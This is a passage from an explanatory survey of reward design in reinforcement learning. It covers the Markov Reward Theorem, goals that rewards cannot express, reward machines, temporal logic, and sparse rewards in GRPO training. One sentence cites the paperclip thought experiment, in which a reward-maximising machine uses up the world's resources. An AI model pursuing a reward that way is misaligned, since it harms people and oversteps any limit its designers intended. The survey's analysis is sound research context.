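- t then B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A straight away

The axiom requires indifference between these gambles. For example, let t be a dull bus ride, A a concert and B a lecture. If γ(t) = 1, each gamble is a fair coin toss. The first gives the ride and then the concert on heads, and the lecture straight away on tails. The second gives the ride and then the lecture on heads, and the concert straight away on tails. Both gambles give a 50% chance of each event, so someone who doesn't mind which event the ride delays will be indifferent.

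Someone less patient would prefer the gamble that never delays the concert. Suppose γ(t) = 0.5 and the utilities are 10 for the concert, 2 for the lecture and −1 for the ride on its own. The ride followed by the concert is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and the ride followed by the lecture is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. The probability of the ride is now two-thirds in each gamble, and both have an expected utility of 10/3.

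Bowling and colleagues' main result, the Markov Reward Theorem, is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and expected utility matches the preferences. This is the familiar recursion for a discounted return, except that the discount can differ between transitions.

To prove the theorem, we set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let r(t) be the utility of t on its own. If A is any history h and B is the empty history, the equation for temporal γ-indifference becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which rearranges to the formula in the theorem. Conversely, if the formula holds, then for any histories A and B, subtracting the formula for B from the formula for A cancels r(t) and gives the axiom.

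The theorem also gives a way to find the reward and the discount from someone's preferences. In the example, one bus ride has utility −1. If two rides in a row have utility −1.5, the second ride counts half as much as the first, so γ = 0.5. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds these utilities by sorting the options and searching for break-even gambles.

Because the discount γ can vary, the theorem covers several kinds of task. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, γ = 1 gives a plain sum, and γ = 0 can mark the end of an episode. The idea builds on Silviu Pitis's *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which derived a discount that depends on the state and action. According to Bowling and colleagues, Pitis showed that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational.

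Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached related results by adding different axioms to the original four. The weakest is memorylessness, which means that the past never changes which of two futures is better. It gives a utility of the form r(t) + m(t)u(h), where m(t) can be any positive number. For example, suppose picking up a token in a game doubles all later points. Doubling doesn't change which future is better, so the preferences are memoryless, but m(t) = 2 when the token is picked up, above the limit of 1 in Bowling and colleagues' theorem.

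A stronger axiom, additivity, forces m(t) to equal 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. Path-obliviousness, which is stronger still, makes utility depend only on the first and last states, through a difference φ(s′) − φ(s) for some function φ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest that this suits chess and tennis, where only the result matters, but not gymnastics or diving, where judges score how the athlete performs.

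### Two goals that no Markov reward expresses

Before these theorems, Abel, Dabney and colleagues found simple goals that no Markov reward can express (*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, 2021). Their two best-known counterexamples each have two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2. The policy π₁₂ takes action 1 in the left state and action 2 in the right state, and the other three policies are named the same way.

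In one counterexample, the agent starts in the left state and can never leave it. The designer considers only the policy π₂₁ acceptable, but π₂₂ differs from it only in the right state. The two policies therefore earn the same rewards under every reward function, so no reward function can make π₂₁ better than π₂₂. A reward function can still make π₂₁ optimal, as it can any stationary deterministic policy, but π₂₂ will then be optimal too.

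The other counterexample is more interesting. The goal is to choose different actions in the two states, so π₁₂ and π₂₁ are acceptable and π₁₁ and π₂₂ are not. Suppose that either action takes the agent to the other state, so that it alternates between left and right. Let L₁ and L₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the left state, and R₁ and R₂ the rewards in the right state. The expected return of a policy is each reward it collects multiplied by the discounted number of times it collects it. Starting on the left with γ = 0.9, these numbers are 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26 for the left state and 0.9 + 0.9³ + … = 4.74 for the right. The expected returns are therefore

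J(π₁₂) = 5.26 L₁ + 4.74 R₂

J(π₂₁) = 5.26 L₂ + 4.74 R₁

J(π₁₁) = 5.26 L₁ + 4.74 R₁

J(π₂₂) = 5.26 L₂ + 4.74 R₂

Adding the two acceptable policies gives 5.26(L₁ + L₂) + 4.74(R₁ + R₂), and adding the two unacceptable ones gives exactly the same total:

J(π₁₂) + J(π₂₁) = J(π₁₁) + J(π₂₂)

If both acceptable policies had higher expected returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward over the four state-action pairs can express the goal. Abel and colleagues report that changing the discount or the transition probabilities doesn't help.

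Whether a reward function can express a goal can depend on whether the acceptable policies must all have the same expected return or only a higher one than every unacceptable policy. Suppose every policy is acceptable except π₂₂. If the other three must have the same expected return, the same equation implies that π₂₂ has it too, so no reward function can exclude π₂₂. If they only need a higher return than π₂₂, a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 works. Abel and colleagues distinguish these two standards, and no reward function expresses the goal of choosing different actions under either one.

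Such failures seem to be common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no such reward. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another, as in the example above.

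The check is efficient. Expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming can then find rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. To keep the list of inequalities short, the algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with unacceptable ones that differ from them in a single state. Abel and colleagues prove that these comparisons are enough.

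They also used the algorithm to design a reward for a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. They accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire chooses a safe direction at right angles to the way forward until a slip carries it onwards. With the designed reward, a learner quickly found one of these policies. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour on average. "Reach the goal and avoid the fire" doesn't specify how much risk is worth taking to save time, but the usual reward implies a particular trade-off, which differed from the one the designers wanted.

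Abel and colleagues prove that even when each of several environments has a suitable reward, there may be no single reward that suits all of them. Bowling and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem because it starts from preferences over histories, and the resulting reward expresses those preferences in every environment.

### Putting more of the past into the state

Bowling and colleagues explain the two counterexamples differently. When the agent can never reach the right-hand state, π₂₁ and π₂₂ produce identical histories. On their account, a goal is a preference between histories, so preferring one of these policies to the other is not a goal. This seems reasonable for training, since a learner can't receive reward in a state it never visits. It would not satisfy a designer who cares what the system would do if it ended up in that state.

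The goal of choosing different actions counts as a preference between histories, but it violates temporal γ-indifference. After action 1 on the left, action 2 is better on the right, but this preference reverses after action 2 on the left. Under the axiom, an earlier transition can weaken a preference between two continuations, or remove it if γ(t) = 0, but never reverse it.

Including the agent's last action in the state solves this problem. The reward can then be 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, and 0 otherwise, including on the first step. With γ = 0.9, π₁₂ and π₂₁ each have a return of 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9, while π₁₁ and π₂₂ have a return of 0. This reward depends only on the current state and action, so it is Markov with respect to the new state. The earlier proof no longer applies, because the same action on the right can now have different rewards depending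 on what the agent did on the left.

Adding one remembered action to the state was enough here, as four frames were enough for the Atari player to see which way a ball was moving. The robot that has to touch the wall needs one extra fact in its state, and so does the player who picks up the token that doubles later points. In the worst case the state has to contain the entire history, which makes any reward Markov, but the learner is then unlikely to see the same state twice. A goal that fails the fifth axiom can therefore still have a usable reward if a short summary of the past is enough to judge what happens next.

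Bowling and colleagues distinguish an agent's own goals, which they call subjective, from a designer's goals, which they call objective. For a subjective goal, the agent must be able to compute the reward from its latest observation and action. For an objective goal, someone else computes the reward and sends it to the agent, and the axioms apply to what the designer observes, which may be much more than the agent observes.

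In the two-state example, a designer who remembers the agent's last action can send the correct rewards even if the agent sees only whether it is on the left or the right. The agent can still get the full return of 9, because π₁₂ needs no memory, but it would see the same action in the same state sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0. Bowling and colleagues also have the designer apply any discounts before sending the rewards, so that the agent only needs to maximise their sum.

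### Are the axioms reasonable?

The most common philosophical objection to the theorem's axioms is to completeness. Anyone who writes a reward function has to put all values on one scale, but Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that some may be impossible to compare, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. They borrow an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect such as length or mass.

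Someone who can't choose between the walk and the breakfast may not be indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, slightly better coffee would be enough to make them choose the breakfast. If they still can't choose when the coffee is better, they neither prefer one option nor value the two equally. No pair of numbers can represent this, because unequal numbers would mean they prefer one option, and equal numbers would mean the better coffee settles the choice.

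A designer who leaves some outcomes uncompared can still write a reward that agrees with every comparison they do make. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that there are usually several ways to complete incomplete preferences. Each resulting reward also ranks the outcomes the designer did not compare, and two rewards that agree with all the designer's comparisons may rank those outcomes in opposite orders. This seems a more practical worry than whether justice and happiness are comparable in principle, because a learner may well face situations the designer never thought to compare.

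Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also question the independence axiom, which rules out some attitudes to risk. They cite the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the axiom. Continuity can also be disputed, since someone might refuse to give up any safety for more speed. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that dropping continuity while keeping memorylessness leads to a list of rewards in order of priority, where a lower reward matters only when the higher ones are tied.

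Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan do not want researchers to abandon rewards, despite their paper's title. They say the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, and credit it with starting much of the field's most successful work. They advise researchers to check what the axioms rule out before writing a reward, and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

A different challenge comes from Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists, who found that people's choices often depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. This might suggest that the theorem does not apply to human goals. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's stated goal is different from their behavior while pursuing it. Someone who wants to save money but buys things on impulse can still have a consistent goal.

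This is a good answer to impulse buying, but it doesn't help with incomparable values, because people may still be unable to compare happiness and justice after thinking carefully about what they want. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their result rests on the assumption that all goals can be stated rationally, which someone who rejects completeness would deny.

The reply is also weaker when designers infer a goal from people's choices instead of asking them to state it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that a reward inferred from behaviour may be inadequate unless the underlying preferences satisfy the axioms. Reward models for language models have this problem, since developers train them on people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose people choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the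 same reward, so it predicts that people will split evenly on every pair.

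## Which goals cannot be written as a reward, and what can express them?

A designer can know exactly which behaviour they prefer even when no Markov reward expresses it. This is the case for most goals that involve balancing several objectives, meeting a constraint, avoiding risk or keeping options open. Adding memory to the state helps when the goal depends on how each run turns out, as avoiding risk does, but helps much less when it depends on averages across runs or on what the learner could have done but didn't. Other ways of writing goals can express many of these, but there are goals they can't express either, and the most expressive are probably impractical to optimise.

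### Several objectives at once

Suppose a delivery robot goes either north or south each morning. Going north gives the northern village a reward of 1 and the southern village 0, and going south does the reverse. If the robot goes north with probability p, the villages' expected returns for the morning are J₁ = p and J₂ = 1 − p. The designer cares about whichever village does worse, so they rank policies by the smaller expected return. This rule, called maximin, ranks p = 0.5 highest.

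A single reward function that gives a for north and b for south has an expected return of pa + (1 − p)b, where p is the probability of going north. This is a straight line in p, so it is either flat or highest at one end, and it can never peak at p = 0.5.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. Suppose a designer has k reward functions, R₁ to R_k, and a rule that ranks policies by their k expected returns. If any single Markov reward gives the same policy ordering, then so does a weighted sum,

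R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_kR_k

so a rule that no weighted sum reproduces has no Markov reward at all.

The proof relies on the single reward's expected return and J₁ to J_k all being linear functions of how often, after discounting, the policy collects each reward. If two policies have the same J₁ to J_k, the rule ranks them equally, so they must also have equal expected returns under the single reward. A linear function that stays constant whenever J₁ to J_k stay constant must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. The rest of the proof shows that the available policies are varied enough for this argument to work. Skalse and Abate compare the result to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, in which a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

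Lexicographic goals, in which one aim comes first and another only breaks ties, also cannot be written as a reward. Suppose a car has three ways of driving, with scores for safety and speed of (1, 0) for slow and safe, (1, 1) for fast and safe, and (0, 1) for fast and reckless. The designer wants safety first, with speed only as a tie-breaker, and tries a reward of 1,000 times the safety score plus the speed score. Always driving slowly and safely scores 1,000. A policy that drives fast and safely but is reckless one time in 2,000 averages 999.5 + 1 = 1,000.5, so it ranks higher despite being less safe. A larger weight on safety makes such misrankings rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

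The weighted reward still ranks the best policy first, since always driving fast and safely scores 1,001. The theorem is about the whole ordering, and a big weight may be good enough for a designer who knows roughly how large the returns can be.

### Constraints

When a goal includes a constraint, a reward may not be able to single out even the best policy. Suppose a courier can ride carefully, delivering 40 parcels a shift with no accidents, or fast, delivering 100 parcels with a 20% chance of an accident. The designer wants as many parcels as possible, provided that at least 90% of shifts are free of accidents. The best policy is to ride fast on a randomly chosen half of shifts and carefully on the rest, which gives exactly 90% accident-free shifts and an average of 70 parcels per shift.

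The obvious reward gives 1 for each parcel and subtracts a penalty for each accident. Always riding fast is best if the penalty is below 300, and always riding carefully is best if it is above 300. At exactly 300, both options and every mixture of them are worth 40, so the reward does not favor an even mixture over any other.

In Skalse and Abate's definition, a constrained goal ranks policies below a threshold by the constrained quantity (here, safety) and policies that meet the threshold by a second quantity. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward produces this ranking unless every policy meets the threshold, no policy exceeds it, or the two quantities rank policies identically. Algorithms for constrained problems exist, but they must treat the constraint separately from the reward.

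### Risk

Many people would take a sure 5 over an even chance of 11 or 0, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually represent this preference with a concave utility function, which grows more slowly as the total increases. If utility is the square root of the total, the sure option has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of (√11 + 0)/2 ≈ 1.66.

If this is the agent's only choice, the designer can use the square roots as rewards. But when rewards accumulate, the right choice depends on past rewards, and a Markov reward does not depend on them. An agent that already has 100 compares √105 = 10.247 with (√111 + √100)/2 = 10.268, so it should now take the gamble.

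Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards put all conceivable runs in the same order, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. No Markov reward can therefore have a return equal to the square root of another's, or any other curved function of it. The proof uses runs that switch between two transitions in different patterns, which can produce any return between the two extremes, much as binary digits can write any number. Runs with equal returns fix how much each transition is worth relative to the others, so only the scale and the starting point can differ.

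An exception is an environment where only one path leads to each state. The state then records everything that has happened, so a Markov reward can express any degree of risk aversion. Skalse and Abate think this is of little use, because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and the reward would not work elsewhere.

A more practical solution is to add the running total to the state and make the reward the change in the total's square root, using the change-in-utility construction for general histories. An agent with nothing would then get 2.24 from the sure option and 1.66 on average from the gamble, while an agent with 100 would get 0.247 and 0.268. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, say that algorithms based on the Bellman equation may need a history of past rewards in the state for this reason. The equation relies on adding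 rewards up, and the square root of a sum isn't the sum of the square roots.

### Keeping options open

The goal "You should always be able to return to the start" requires a robot to keep a way back open, even if it never goes back. Skalse and Abate call goals like this modal, a term from philosophy for facts about what is possible or necessary.

Suppose the corridor has a door between cells 1 and 2, and the robot may go through it only if it opens both ways. The robot could make exactly the same moves with either kind of door, so whether it acted acceptably depends on whether it would get back if it tried. Remembering more of the past doesn't help, because the robot may never have tried the door from the other side.

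A designer who knows whether the door is one-way can write an ordinary reward, with a penalty for going through if it is. Skalse and Abate prove that a suitable reward exists for any modal goal in any single environment, but that no one reward works in all environments unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. They argue that writing a separate reward for each environment defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant to work in environments the designer hasn't mapped.

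They sketch an alternative in which the agent learns a second value function for getting back to the start. It then multiplies its ordinary reward by a number close to 1 when getting back is easy and 0 when it is impossible. The robot would earn nothing behind the one-way door. They didn't test this, and it would need adjusting for negative rewards, because multiplying a penalty by 0 makes a dead end look attractive.

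Such goals could be useful when a robot trains in a simulation. If the simulation underestimates some dangers, a robot that avoids states that could quickly lead to an accident has more room for error than one that only avoids accidents.

### Is a single reward enough?

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. They imagined an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect many, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, use tools, persuade people to help and set up a company. They also claimed that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk. They thought research should focus on the general problem of maximising a scalar reward, because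 its solution would also cover special cases, and methods built for special cases rarely generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that the single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. Their main technical objection is that weighted sums miss some reasonable compromises. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. If the weights add up to 1, one of the first two options always scores at least 5, while the third scores 4, so no weighting selects the compromise.

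This objection depends on whether averages matter. Tossing a coin to choose between the first two options gives an average of (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. But if the objectives are a passenger's safety and comfort, a comfortable trip tomorrow doesn't make up for a dangerous one today, so the compromise may be best.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue for keeping objectives separate on practical grounds. An agent that does so can learn policies for several sets of priorities at once and switch between them quickly when people change their minds. It can also report which trade-off led to a bad decision, whereas an agent with a single reward can only report that the action had the highest value. They find the pebble collector alarming because it resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up all the world's resources.

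The biological argument that animals have no single reward is less convincing. It rests on the fact that food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, but a single reward can account for this if the state includes how hungry and thirsty the animal is.

Enlarging the state lets a reward reproduce the maximin ranking for some policies. Suppose the delivery robot's state includes the direction it took yesterday and, as in the two-state example, it gets a reward of 1 whenever it changes direction. A robot that ignores this information and goes north with probability p changes direction with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability is highest at p = 0.5 and ranks all such policies exactly as maximin does.

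But the robot can now use its memory too. With γ = 0.9, a robot that picks its first direction at random and then alternates has an expected return of 9, while one that tosses a coin every morning has an expected return of 4.5. Maximin ranks them equally, because both serve the two villages equally. Skalse and Abate's theorem about weighted sums also applies to the enlarged problem, so no other reward would get the whole ordering right either.

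Maximin prefers a coin toss between north and south to either direction for certain, which violates the independence axiom. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) ask whether goals that break such axioms can be reasonable. For the two villages, this preference seems sensible, because over many mornings the coin toss feeds both of them.

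Vamplew and colleagues have the better case about which goals a single reward can express. The only combinations of expected returns it can represent are weighted ones, and it can represent attitudes to risk only if the state contains enough of the past. But this doesn't refute the broader claim of *Reward is Enough*, which is about what could make an agent intelligent. Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a single reward might develop several internal objectives, as animals did under evolution, but they think it would be easier to build them in.

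### Separate rewards and functions of the return

The most direct alternative is to give the agent a list of rewards, known as a vector reward, and a utility function u that combines them. The designer has to decide whether to apply u before or after averaging over runs, and Vamplew and colleagues set out the two options in their 2024 paper:

u(E[G₁], E[G₂], …) or E[u(G₁, G₂, …)]

Suppose u takes the smaller of two returns and the delivery robot tosses a coin to choose which village to serve. The first formula averages each village's return before taking the smaller, which gives 0.5. The second takes the smaller return on each run, which is always 0 because one village gets nothing. The first suits goals about long-run averages, and the second suits goals where every run matters.

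When u is smooth, the first formula works with gradient methods such as REINFORCE. Skalse and Abate suggest weighting the gradient of each expected return by how fast u changes with that return. For example, u = J₁ × J₂ is a smooth substitute for maximin in the two-village problem. The weights are then J₂ for the north and J₁ for the south. If the robot goes north 80% of the time, the weights are 0.2 for the north and 0.8 for the south, which pushes it towards the village it visits less. At any moment the agent is following a weighted sum of rewards, but the weights change as it learns.

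A utility function can also be useful with a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues give the example u = −|ω − G|, which is highest when the return G equals a target ω, so the agent has no reason to exceed the target.

Vamplew and colleagues also describe a mining company that must choose between normal operations and a risky search for new deposits. If it mines too little, it breaks a contract, pays a penalty and harms its reputation by an amount h that nobody can measure. Suppose the contract is for 100 tonnes, each tonne is worth 1 and the penalty is 20. Normal operations yield 110 tonnes, while the search yields 220 or 40 with equal probability. The search is worth (220 + 40 − 20 − h)/2 = 120 − h/2 on average, so it is better only if h is below 20. They propose learning a policy for each of many values of h and letting the managers choose, instead of asking an engineer to guess h before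 training.

### Running a reward machine

When a goal depends on the order of events, the designer can use a reward machine, which has a small set of internal states and moves between them when certain events happen. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives an example based on Minecraft. An agent has to pick up equipment, find gold or platinum and take it to a marketplace without falling into a trap. Gold earns a reward of 1 and platinum earns 1.1.

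Their machine has five states, which we can call start, equipped, carrying gold, carrying platinum and finished. Here is a successful run:

| Step | Event | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | start | 0 |
| 2 | finds equipment | equipped | 0 |
| 3 | none | equipped | 0 |
| 4 | finds platinum | carrying platinum | 0 |
| 5 | none | carrying platinum | 0 |
| 6 | none | carrying platinum | 0 |
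| 7 | reaches marketplace | finished | 1.1 |

If the agent finds platinum before it has any equipment, the machine stays in the start state, and going to the marketplace earns nothing. A trap sends the machine straight to the finished state with a reward of 0.

Arriving at the marketplace can earn 0, 1 or 1.1, so the reward isn't Markov if the state is only the agent's position. It becomes Markov when the state also includes the machine's state. Remembering the robot's last action works the same way, but here the machine defines exactly what has to be remembered. The number of states grows at most fivefold, however long the run.

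A reward machine can also speed up learning. QRM, a version of Q-learning for reward machines, uses each move to update the value estimates for every machine state. When an agent without equipment walks over platinum, it earns nothing, but the algorithm can still work out what that step would have led to with equipment.

Sometimes the agent has to infer the machine from the rewards it receives, which is hard if the rewards are noisy. If the market price varies, two identical trips might earn 0.95 and 1. No ordinary machine can produce both rewards for the same trip, so an inference method may keep adding states to explain random differences. Corazza and colleagues (2022, extended in 2025) therefore let each transition give a probability distribution over rewards. They prove that two such machines lead to the same optimal policy if their average rewards always match, so the agent doesn't need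 to learn the exact distributions. Their inference method assumes a known limit on the size of the noise. In two case studies, it did better than methods that ignore noise.

### Temporal logic

A formula in linear temporal logic is either true or false of a whole run. It combines "and", "or" and "not" with the time operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The goal of touching the left wall before going to cell 3 could be written as "eventually (the robot touches the wall and eventually reaches cell 3)". A policy's score is the probability that its run makes the formula true.

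Goals have the advantage of being easy to combine. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) imagine a rat that knows two routes to a big piece of cheese, one past a small blue piece on one side and the other past a small pink piece on the other side. Averaging the routes takes the rat down the middle, where it misses both small pieces. If the rat combines the goals first and then plans a route, it gets all three pieces. Adding rewards isn't a reliable way to do this. If a runner gets 1 for finishing a marathon and 1 for avoiding injury, finishing with an injury scores the same as staying at home.

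However, a true-or-false score is crude. The formula "eventually reach cell 3" gives the same score to a robot that takes three moves as to one that takes three million.

Some formulas are also impossible to learn reliably. Suppose a robot should always avoid a fire, and it has two ways of walking. The first never touches the fire, and the second has a one-in-a-million chance of touching it at each step. Over an endless run, the second is certain to touch the fire, so the first scores 1 and the second scores 0. But a robot that tries the second for 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of noticing nothing wrong. More practice would reveal this particular risk, but the risk could always be smaller, so no amount of practice fixed in advance can guarantee a good choice.

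Discounted rewards avoid this problem by giving less weight to the distant future. With a reward of −1 for each touch and γ = 0.9, the riskier way of walking lowers the return by only 0.00001 on average, so choosing it by mistake makes little difference. A time limit has a similar effect. Under "avoid the fire for the next 1,000 steps", the riskier way of walking succeeds at least 99.9% of the time. Either change makes the goal learnable, but also slightly different from the one the designer intended.

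### Comparing seventeen ways to write a goal

Abel and Ho borrow a distinction from linguistics between an expression's form and its meaning. A reward function is the form, and the preferences it represents are the meaning. Two reward functions with different numbers can represent the same preferences, just as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" mean the same thing. We can then ask which meanings a given language for goals can express.

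Subramani and colleagues answered this for 17 such languages, which they call formalisms. They count one formalism as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every policy ordering that the other can. They compared all 289 ordered pairs and found five practical formalisms that can each express something the other four cannot:

| Formalism | Score of a policy | A limitation |
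|---|---|---|
| Reward machines | Expected discounted sum of the machine's rewards | The score can't jump when the policy changes slightly |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that the formula is true | It can't give three certain outcomes three different scores |
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | It can't separate policies that differ only early on |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected return minus a penalty that depends on the policy's action probabilities | Its rewards can't depend on earlier events |
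| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | Any chosen function of the expected return | It can't separate policies with the same expected return |

In the fire example, the score under the temporal formula jumps from 1 to 0 as soon as there is any risk, while a discounted reward changes only slightly. A regularised objective can include a bonus for unpredictability, which would make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. An outer nonlinear reward can express the goal of succeeding at least half the time, with no credit for doing better. A utility function over runs can't, because if success is worth more than failure, a higher chance of success is always better.

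Some formalisms can express all five, but only with impractical tools. One group needs a separate reward function for every possible transition, or 40,000 of them in an environment with 100 states and 4 actions. A less expressive group covers every objective that depends on the average of some score for each run. It can match reward machines, temporal logic and limit average rewards, but not the other two. One formalism in this group works by storing an entire run in the digits of its return. For example, if γ = 0.1 and each transition has a different whole-number reward from 1 to 8, a return beginning 3.17 means that the first three transitions were the ones with rewards 3, 1 and 7. A second function can then decode the return and give the run any score the designer chooses. Subramani and colleagues point out that computers can't store numbers precisely enough for this to work on long runs.

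Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their ranking is practical to optimise in general, but they didn't test this. Abel and Ho's survey suggests that expressiveness and ease of optimisation don't always conflict. It lists several alternatives, including average rewards, constraints and temporal logic, as more expressive than Markov rewards while still allowing dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation of values that makes Markov rewards convenient. Average rewards aren't more expressive in every respect, though. Subramani and colleagues prove that discounted Markov rewards can express some orderings that average rewards can't, because differences confined to the start of a run affect a discounted total but not a long-run average.

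The ranking also depends on which policies are allowed. Subramani and colleagues considered only policies that ignore the past, and some of their results change when policies can use memory. The delivery robot that alternates and the one that tosses a coin go north equally often, so a formalism that depends only on how often each transition happens cannot distinguish them, even if it is near the top of the ranking. Reward machines are near the bottom, but one that rewards changing direction gives the alternating robot twice the return of the other.

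## How do sparse and delayed rewards change what is learned?

A reward function can specify a goal correctly but still make it hard to learn. When rewards are rare or delayed, the best policy may be the same as with frequent, immediate rewards, but a learner needs far more experience to find it and may never succeed. Designers often add extra rewards for progress, which can make learning much faster. These rewards can also change which policy is best if the learner keeps them after losing the progress that earned them.

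### Finding the first reward

A learner that has never received a reward has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it has to find its first reward by chance. The lecture slides *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) use the example of training a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who gives a treat only for the complete task may never give one, because a dog acting at random may never complete it.

The chance of reaching a reward shrinks as the task gets longer, and how fast it shrinks depends on how much progress a mistake undoes. In the corridor, a robot that moves left or right at random takes 12 moves on average to get from cell 0 to cell 3. Reaching a cell N places away takes N(N + 1) moves on average, so reaching the far end of a thousand-cell corridor takes about a million. This is slow but possible, because each wrong move loses only one cell.

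If any wrong move ended the run, the robot would have to make all N moves correctly, which has a probability of 1 in 2ᴺ. That is 1 in 8 for three moves and about 1 in a million for 20. A time limit can reduce the odds just as much. If each run stops after 1,000 moves, a robot moving at random reaches the end of the thousand-cell corridor less than once in 10³⁰⁰ runs.

Language models have an easier start because they learn a lot from text before reinforcement learning begins. But a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each step of a problem right still solves only 12% of 20-step problems and 0.5% of 50-step problems.

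### Working out which action earned it

Once a reward arrives, the learner has to work out which of its earlier actions helped. Researchers call this credit assignment, and it gets harder as the delay grows.

Suppose the corridor robot uses a simple form of Q-learning. After each move, it replaces its estimate for that move with the reward plus 0.9 times its best estimate in the next cell. All estimates start at 0. The first time the robot reaches cell 3, only the estimate for moving right in cell 2 changes, from 0 to 1. On the next run, the estimate for moving right in cell 1 becomes 0.9, and on the run after that, the estimate for moving right in cell 0 becomes 0.81. The reward's effect spreads back one cell per run, so in a thousand-cell corridor it would take 999 runs to reach the start, even if the robot walked straight to the end every time. Storing old moves and learning from them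 again can reduce the number of runs needed.

REINFORCE credits the reward immediately, but to every action in the run. If the robot moves right, left, right, right and right, its return is 0.66, and the update makes all five moves more likely, including the wasted move left. Only averaging over many runs, some of which take the direct route and return 0.81, reveals that this move was a mistake. In a run of thousands of steps, most of the credited actions may have had nothing to do with the reward.

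### When every answer gets the same score

Sparse rewards cause a particular problem for group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a variant of PPO that developers use to train language models on problems with checkable answers. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers and a verifier scores them. GRPO then gives answer i an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

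Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026). Every advantage is then 0, and the group contributes no gradient apart from any KL penalty. The same happens if all eight are right. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such problems "zero-variance prompts".

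The objective still has a slope in these cases. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, changing its parameters could raise that rate, but 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no right answer to learn from. *Learning on the Job* (2025) shows that advantages are largest on average when the model succeeds half the time. With a success rate of p and a very large group, their average size is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at p = 0.5, 0.6 at p = 0.1 and 0.2 at p = 0.01.

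One remedy is to skip the uninformative problems. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. Training reached the same performance sooner. But the model gets no help with problems it can't yet solve, because they drop out of the batch.

Another approach is to keep sampling answers to the same problem until there is at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that this takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers on average, where p is the probability that an answer succeeds. That is about 10 answers at p = 0.1 and about 1,000 at p = 0.001.

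*EmoGavel* (2026), which trains models to judge emotional content, adds the correct answer to any group where all the model's answers are wrong, and gives it a positive advantage. The model can then imitate that answer, even if it would rarely have found it itself. This works only if the designer already has the correct answer, so training on these groups is more or less supervised learning.

### Bonuses for progress

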